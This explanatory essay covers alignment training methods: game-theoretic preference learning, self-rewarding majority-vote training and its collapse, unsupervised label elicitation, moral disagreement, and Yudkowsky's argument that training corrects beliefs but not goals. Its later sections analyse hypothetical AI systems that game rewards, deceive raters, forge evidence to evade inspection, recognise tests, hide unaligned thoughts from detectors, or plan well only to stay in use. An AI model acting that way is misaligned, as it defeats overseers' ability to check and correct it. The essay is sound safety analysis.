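Game-theoretic training avoids the single score. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies compete to give the response that people prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes the objective as

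$$\max_{\pi_1}\,\min_{\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1,\; y_2 \sim \pi_2}\left[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\right].$$

In the cycle, a policy that always answers A is guaranteed only a third of the votes, because its opponent can answer C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time gets half of the votes against any opponent, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by majority. In the example with groups of 60 and 40 percent, the policy would therefore always answer A, as it would with a majority of 51 percent. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes that the policy instead reflect groups in proportion to their size. If that meant matching first choices, the policy would answer A 60 percent of the time and B 40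 percent. Gradient training can optimize any of these objectives, but it can't determine which is fairest.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

When an answer exists but nobody can check it, researchers have tried rewarding agreement instead of correctness. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

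| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The Qwen2.5-Math results should be treated with caution, because random rewards also raised that model's score on MATH-500 and the model may have memorised some of the test's problems. But the Llama model also improved on all three tests.

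Voting can account for a large gain by itself. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and each answer has a 70 percent chance of being right on nine tenths of them and a 30 percent chance on the rest. A single answer is right 66 percent of the time, but the majority of many answers is right on 90 percent of the questions. Training on the majority answer can therefore raise accuracy from 66 to 90 percent. On the remaining tenth, where the majority is wrong, it lowers accuracy from 30 percent to zero because the model learns to assign all its probability to the wrong answer.

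He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived how quickly this happens. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and τ the strength of the penalty for diverging from the current policy. If a round of training fully optimises the reward, the new probability *p*′ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\tau}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With τ = 1, an answer that starts at 40 percent probability rises to 64, 83 and then 93 percent, whether or not it is right. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues proved that the probability still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same.

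A small Qwen model was trained on single problems with a reward for confidence. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became more confident in its first answer. On two, its answer changed from wrong to right, and on one, from right to wrong.

Some of the models that Zuo and colleagues trained did better than their own initial majority vote, which the yes-or-no example can't explain. Zuo and colleagues pointed out that rewards can be accurate when labels are not. On AIME 2024, the majority label was right only 37 percent of the time at first, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most also differed from the wrong label, and so correctly received a reward of 0.

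Rewards that are mostly correct can still push a model in the wrong direction. Suppose training rewards the most common answer, which is wrong and has probability 0.17, while the right answer has probability 0.05 and the rest are scattered. The reward is correct for 78 percent of samples, but by the formula π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*), the push is +0.14 on the common wrong answer and −0.0085 on the right one.

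The extra gains more likely come from improvements that carry over between problems. He and colleagues found such an effect in six runs. Each run used a problem where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, yet the model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Some of the improvement may also be in how models present their work. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model's answers became 73 percent shorter as its accuracy rose from 26 to 71 percent.

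### When agreement becomes the goal

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward in longer runs. On two of three training sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about the same peak accuracy as it did when trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had started to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This behavior earns the maximum reward because the model's answers to each question always match.

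He et al. compared five rewards based on the agreement among a model's answers or on its confidence, and with all five, accuracy rose and then fell. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, while rewarding low entropy made them repetitive. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues could delay or avoid the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, or by taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model. A labelled sample of 1 percent of the data was enough to determine when to stop training. The risk of collapse was also lower with very small training sets. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model's samples soon all agreed, so training effectively stopped.

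### Mistakes that every sample shares

The majority reward is computed from the model's answers alone. If the correct answer to a question were different, the rewards and gradients would stay the same, so the training signal is the same for a shared mistake as for shared knowledge. If all eight samples treat 1900 as a leap year, they all get a reward of 1 and training changes nothing. If only six do, training makes the mistake more common.

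More votes don't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes on a yes-or-no question grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. It also calculates how many independent votes *n* correlated ones are worth, measured by how much the vote share varies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma},$$

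where γ is the correlation between two votes. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten.

Taking a vote among different models may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent, even though 98.4 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to share their mistakes, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

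A check must add information that the samples lack. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check answers, which can prevent a popular wrong answer from winning the vote. He et al. also consider outside checks more promising than further refining the model's own confidence. For instance, a program can numerically test a proposed solution to an integral even if no human knows the answer, but some questions have no such test.

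### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement across a whole set of questions. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for labels that a base model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. The score for a set of labels *D* is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\left(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}\right) - I(D),$$

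where *I*(*D*) counts contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. The search starts from about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps every change that raises the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with reference labels |
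|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to GSM8K problems | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which author is male | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Alpaca's reference labels came from individual human raters, and the other tasks used the recorded correct answers. On the last task, people were right only about 60 percent of the time, so training on their labels would have limited the model. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on production-quality human labels. It did better in chat and safety and worse in mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may share some of the assistant's biases.

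The information in these labels comes from the text the base model learned from, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the whole process, including that earlier training, as semi-supervised. Wen and colleagues showed the limit by testing ICM on a rule that the model had no way of knowing. The rule was that the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

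Consistency also fails to rule out many wrong labellings. Giving every example the same label makes the labels easy to predict, and without the penalty for contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always ended that way. The penalty doesn't rule out reversing every preference, because that creates no contradictions, so the method relies on the model having already learned what "more helpful" means.

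Labels can also be consistent while tracking the wrong property. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several related methods, though not ICM itself. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness.

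In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with claims about political values. They wanted methods to be confident about the mathematics and undecided about the values, but the methods that had no correct labels for this mixture were about equally confident about both.

### Moral questions

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Other philosophers hold that the right answer is the one people would accept if they knew the facts and reflected carefully. On both views, moral judgements have something to converge on. Supporters of these views point out that many moral disputes rest on factual mistakes or self-interest, and that slavery, once widely accepted, now has almost no defenders. People also revise their views when shown that two of their judgements conflict, which makes sense if they are trying to get an answer right.

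Opponents deny that there is any such answer. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to describe facts that don't exist, and expressivists think these claims express attitudes. Relativists accept moral truths, but only relative to a society or outlook. All of them can explain growing agreement by shared upbringing, trade or political power, without assuming that people are discovering a truth. They also point out that consistency doesn't settle every dispute. One person may always favour the greatest total welfare, and another may refuse ever to harm one person to help others. Both can be consistent and still disagree about killing one person to save five.

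Realists reply that experts also disagree about history and physics, where there are plainly facts. Opponents answer that new evidence could settle those disputes, whereas nobody has found a comparable test for ethics. If people who start from different views would reach the same conclusions after enough reflection, those conclusions could serve as a stable target even if no moral facts exist. Otherwise, the target would depend on whose reflection the developer chose to follow.

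Training data can't resolve the dispute over whether moral facts exist. Suppose every rater in a slaveholding society approves of slavery, and a model predicts their approval perfectly, so every residual is zero. A realist would call the approval a systematic error, while an error theorist would say there is no moral fact for the model to get wrong.

Developers can still train models on narrower questions. Wen and colleagues suggest that people write the principles, have the model label which of two responses follows them better, and check that it interprets the principles as intended. A model could also forecast what a group would conclude after hearing the facts and discussing them. Once the group has held that discussion, the difference between its conclusion and the forecast is the residual.

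## Does training correct beliefs but not goals?

People who disagree about ethics can still agree that an AI system should not kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that current training methods are not on course to secure even that minimum for very powerful systems. One of his main reasons is that training corrects a system's false beliefs but has no comparable way to correct its goals.

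"Belief" and "goal" are loose terms when applied to a neural network. Here, a belief is whatever in the system determines its predictions, and a goal is whatever determines which outcomes it steers towards. A system is aligned if its goals fit what its designers want. Its capabilities are what it can do.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky writes that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A false belief, or a faulty way of forming beliefs, leads to wrong predictions whose residuals have a pattern, and gradient steps reduce those residuals. Factual questions also have roughly one right answer each, so training pushes every system towards the same beliefs.

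Unlike beliefs, goals have no single correct answer. Many goals are internally consistent, and a system that examined its own goal could continue to endorse it. If several goals lead to the same actions in every training case, the loss is the same for all of them.

The signal is also unreliable. A system could earn a high rating by deceiving, threatening or replacing the person who rates its output. Yudkowsky therefore denies that a reward is ground truth about whether an output was aligned. Even honest ratings contain what he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts the ratings perfectly has learned those errors, and a system that maximises the predicted rating will search for outputs that raters mistakenly rate highly.

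He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He expects a powerful system's skills to carry over to situations unlike those in training better than its good behaviour does, partly because he thinks general intelligence has a simple core that training can find, and alignment has no such core. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes. Their descendants developed the skills to fly to the Moon, but they also invented contraception, which prevents them from passing on their genes.

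The argument combines two problems that can occur separately. Biased ratings give training the wrong target. Even a perfect reward does not determine which goal the agent learns if several goals earn that reward equally in training, as happened with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

### Do false beliefs always produce a loss?

Reality affects training only through recorded outcomes. For a base model, those outcomes are text, so training can strengthen a popular superstition. Other false beliefs have no consequences that anyone records. A program can check a mathematical proof, but nobody has a similar checker for military strategy or moral philosophy.

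The loss also does not distinguish beliefs from goals, since it depends only on the model's outputs on the training cases. The classifier that identified birds by the background had something like a false belief, and training did not correct it.

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument can grant this and still argue that prediction data do more to correct beliefs than goals. A flaw in reasoning that spoils predictions about chemistry will probably spoil predictions about medicine too, so data from one field help to correct errors in another. But caring less about human welfare doesn't make a system worse at predicting how long a parcel will take to arrive, so delivery data wouldn't correct that flaw.

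Predictions can also be compared with what actually happens, without anyone having to judge the outcome. The delivery company will know tomorrow how long today's deliveries took, even if nobody there could have predicted it. But no such record will show whether the system that planned the routes had the right goal. The asymmetry is therefore a matter of degree, since there are usually more independent ways to check for false beliefs than for wrong goals.

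### Can a wrong goal go uncorrected?

Critics reply that developers choose the loss function. If half of the training examples reward honest and helpful behavior, a system that behaves otherwise incurs a loss, just as it would for getting a date wrong. The feedback can also become more detailed as the system improves. For example, once a model has learned to keep a user's secrets, training can teach it the exceptions, such as a secret plan to hurt someone.

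All of this feedback applies to behaviour, and two systems with different goals can behave identically. For example, one program might plan delivery routes in order to get parcels to customers, while another plans them in order to stay in use for as long as possible, because it believes good routes are the best way to achieve that. Both produce the same routes in training, so they get the same rewards. If the second program later learns that nobody can replace it, it no longer has a reason to plan good routes, but the first still does.

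Critics can answer that nothing in training favours the second program. The wish to stay in use isn't rewarded, and a system that has to work out why good routes serve some other purpose seems more complicated than one that just aims for good routes. Gradient descent does often find simple solutions. But a solution that is simple for a network may not look simple to a person, as was shown when training on insecure code led to misbehaviour in other areas. Training also doesn't penalise the unwanted goal as long as the routes stay good.

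A related objection is that a reward makes the outputs that earned it more likely, but doesn't require the system to represent the reward, let alone want it. A system could therefore learn to be helpful without trying to take control of its ratings, much as someone can avoid an addictive drug while knowing that taking it would make them crave more.

This is a good objection to any argument that assumes a trained system will maximise its reward. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's argument, because he also says that training on an exact loss doesn't create a system that pursues that loss. A system that doesn't pursue reward may pursue what its designers intended or something else, and the objection doesn't show which.

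The two sides also disagree about whether learning some human values leads a model to learn others. Defenders of the argument say that learning half of what people value creates no pressure to learn the other half, while learning half of a set of skills often helps with the rest. The experiments on emergent misalignment count against a strong version of this claim, because they showed that a model's dispositions are not independent of each other. If training in one harmful trait can produce others, the same may be true of helpful traits, though those experiments did not test that.

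### Rewards that deception can earn

How much does it matter that raters can be fooled? Suppose the company gives a routing system 1 point for every parcel logged as delivered. A real attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time. The system can also log a delivery that never happened. Inspectors catch a share *a* of these false entries, and each one they catch costs the system *c* points. Real attempts then earn more on average if

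$$0.9 \;>\; (1-a) - ac, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad a(1+c) > 0.1.$$

The inspectors have to catch more than 10 percent of the false entries if there is no penalty, but only 1 percent if the penalty is 9 points.

So an imperfect signal can still favour the right behaviour if the checks are good enough. But the checks become less effective if the system gets better at evading them. If it learns to forge doorbell photographs that pass nine inspections out of ten, the company needs ten times as many inspections to catch the same share. If the forgeries pass every inspection, *a* is zero, and no penalty can make honesty the better strategy.

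Yudkowsky's claim that no reliable ground truth exists is therefore strictly correct, but the consequences depend on how well people can check the system's work. He expects a much more capable system to find deceptions that people can't detect. His critics expect people to keep improving the checks, with help from AI systems that are easier to trust. Given the inequality, either side needs to establish whether the catch rate stays high enough as capabilities grow.

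### A little performance or far more?

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* covers part of this dispute. In it, Simplicia questions a pessimist called Doomimir. At one point she brings up the image networks that learned to recognise digits from mostly wrong labels, and asks why biased human ratings would reduce performance by more than a little if networks tolerate so much noise.

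Part of the answer is that random noise cancels and bias doesn't. But a rare bias may still do little harm to a model that only imitates. The amount of harm depends on how hard the system searches for high ratings. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits a mistake that raters make, and so gets a higher rating than any honest output. If a developer draws *n* outputs from the original model and keeps the one with the highest rating, the probability of picking an exploit is

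$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

| Outputs compared | Probability that the winner is an exploit | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.5 |

The raters make the same mistake in every row, but it has almost no effect in the top row and determines nearly every answer in the bottom one. Whether Simplicia or Doomimir is right therefore depends on how strong the optimisation is as well as how good the ratings are.

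Optimists often point out that developers limit this search by penalising divergence from a base model whose behaviour they know. Pessimists doubt that the limit guarantees anything people care about. It does guarantee something, because grouping outputs into exploits and non-exploits can't increase the divergence between two models. If exploits have probability ε in the original model, their new probability *p* must satisfy

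$$p \log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \;\leq\; K,$$

where *K* is the permitted divergence. With ε at one in 10,000, a limit of 0.1 keeps *p* to about 2 percent and a limit of 1 keeps it to about 16 percent.

The guarantee improves only slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. With *K* = 1, an output that the original model would give once in a billion answers could still make up about 6 percent of answers. These figures are upper limits, which a real policy would reach only if it used all its permitted divergence on the exploit. They support the view that staying close to a base model reduces the danger, but a limit of a few percent does not protect against a behaviour that must never happen.

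### Knowing what people value

If a machine could judge outcomes as well as people do, developers might use its judgement as the missing signal. Matthew Barnett claims in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already made much of this problem easier than MIRI's researchers once suggested.

Barnett distinguishes three achievements that discussions often confuse. A system may understand human values, meaning it could predict people's judgements if it tried. Developers may be able to specify those values, meaning they have a function they can query about whether an outcome is good or bad. A system may also care about the values and therefore act on them. Understanding alone doesn't provide a specification, because a system that understands the values could lie about them or refuse to answer.

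GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett takes this as evidence that it was easier than expected to specify values to about the standard of an ordinary person's judgement. His test case is a story Nate Soares of MIRI told in a 2017 talk. Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because its instructions leave out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so dramatically at such tasks.

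Barnett explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI systems not to understand them. MIRI's researchers have answered that the main difficulty was always getting AI systems to care. Soares wrote that most of the alignment problem lay in pointing a powerful system at any goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. Barnett replies by citing earlier MIRI texts that treated specifying the goal as hard too. He also quotes Rob Bensinger, another MIRI researcher, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language abilities so early.

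What a good specification would achieve matters more than the historical dispute. A developer could reward one model using another's judgements, which would help where ratings are missing or biased. But the judge would also be a trained model, and optimisation could exploit it as it did the proxy reward models. A model that judges only as well as an ordinary person may also misjudge plans that no ordinary person could assess. Even a perfect specification would not stop a system from learning a different goal that earned the same rewards in training.

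Barnett's evidence therefore weakens the case that human values are too complicated for a machine to capture. It has little bearing on the route-planning example, in which both programs may represent exactly what the company wants.

### Which generalises further?

Some researchers argue, contrary to Yudkowsky, that alignment should generalise further than capabilities. An honest accountant who moves abroad is still honest but has to learn a new tax code. Similarly, a system with the goal of helping people can apply that goal to any subject, but needs further data to become competent in each one. Judging a result is also often easier than producing it, and a base model trains on a great deal of text about what people value before it can do much else.

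But the example assumes that the accountant was honest from the start. One who kept honest books only because auditors checked every page could have the same record, yet might behave differently in a country without auditors. The case for alignment generalising further is strong for a system that already has the intended goal, but whether the system has that goal is in dispute.

Yudkowsky's evolutionary example is weaker than it first looks. Natural selection acted on genomes, which can specify only crude desires, such as those for food and comfort. It had no means of describing a goal to people or correcting them during their lifetimes. Developers can describe the conduct they want in detail, supply millions of examples, and correct a model while it is learning. It may be more accurate to compare the genome to the program that trains a network, and a person's upbringing and experience to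 the training itself.

People have also kept many of the drives that evolution gave them. They still avoid injury and mostly look after their children, even in surroundings their ancestors never saw. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that evolution differs from gradient descent, and answers that evolution is the only known case of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. That case shows that such a process can produce minds with goals other than the one it selected for. But we can't infer much from one case about how often this happens, especially under a different process.

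Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the two sides imagining different conditions. Optimists tend to picture developers who train a model, test it, add examples of whatever went wrong to the training data, and then train a slightly more capable model. Each new kind of situation then soon enters the training data, so training can correct the systematic errors that occur there.

Pessimists tend to picture a system that goes on learning by itself. A group of mathematicians could work in isolation for a month and, without any new data, learn more mathematics by proposing ideas, discarding the ones that didn't hold up, and building on the rest. A system that did this in every field could acquire concepts and options that its supervisors had never considered. It would then have to keep behaving well without further correction, even though it had learned to do so with its old concepts.

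Gradual progress in hardware or training does not rule this out. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, yet what people can do has changed enormously without anyone retraining them from outside. But such a transition need not happen overnight, and supervisors who could follow the system's reasoning and keep correcting it would remove much of this particular danger. Tests on closely supervised systems give little direct evidence about what happens when supervision stops.

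Developers cannot close the gap with data for the most dangerous situations. As Yudkowsky points out, nobody can train a system by letting it kill its operators and then assigning a loss. Those situations have to stay outside the training distribution, so good behaviour in them must come from generalisation. Developers can build harmless imitations, but a capable system might recognise the difference. Yudkowsky stresses that the problem is not impossible in principle, but he thinks it is difficult because developers have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

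### What behaviour can reveal about goals

Developers mostly learn about a model's goals by testing what it does. The value of a passed test depends on how likely a model with the wrong goal would be to pass it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a harmful goal. A model with the intended goal always passes, and one with the harmful goal passes each test with probability *q*, independently of the others. After *n* passes, the odds that the goal is harmful are

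$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times q^n.$$

If a model with a harmful goal would pass each test with probability *q* = 0.9, twenty passes reduce the probability that the model has such a goal from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. With *q* = 0.99, they reduce it only to 8.3 percent. If such a model recognises every test and behaves well on all of them, *q* is 1 and the probability stays at 10 percent however many tests it passes.

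A failed test is clearer evidence about a model's behaviour than about its goals. It shows that training did not produce the intended behaviour in that case, but the model may have misunderstood the task, learned a bad habit, or pursued a different goal. Changing the test conditions can help separate these explanations, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

Anthropic's experiments on models that learned to cheat provide evidence for both sides. The later chat training had a limited effect, as one would expect if training corrects only the behaviour it measures. But the reworded prompt worked, which suggests that developers can study and influence how behaviour generalises, at least in models like these. Neither result shows what such a model would do with far greater abilities and no supervision.

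How developers respond to a failed test also affects how reliably a later pass indicates a harmless goal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful goal, and a test catches 90 of them. If the developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models, or 1.1 percent, have a harmful goal. Suppose they instead train the 90 until they pass, which changes the goal in half of them but only teaches the other half to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, and 55 of them, or 5.5 percent, have a harmful goal.

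The same applies to tests that look inside the network. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Nobody knows the proportions in advance, and the half used above is only an illustration. A developer can still learn something from tests kept out of training altogether, provided the model treats them the same as the situations they are meant to represent.
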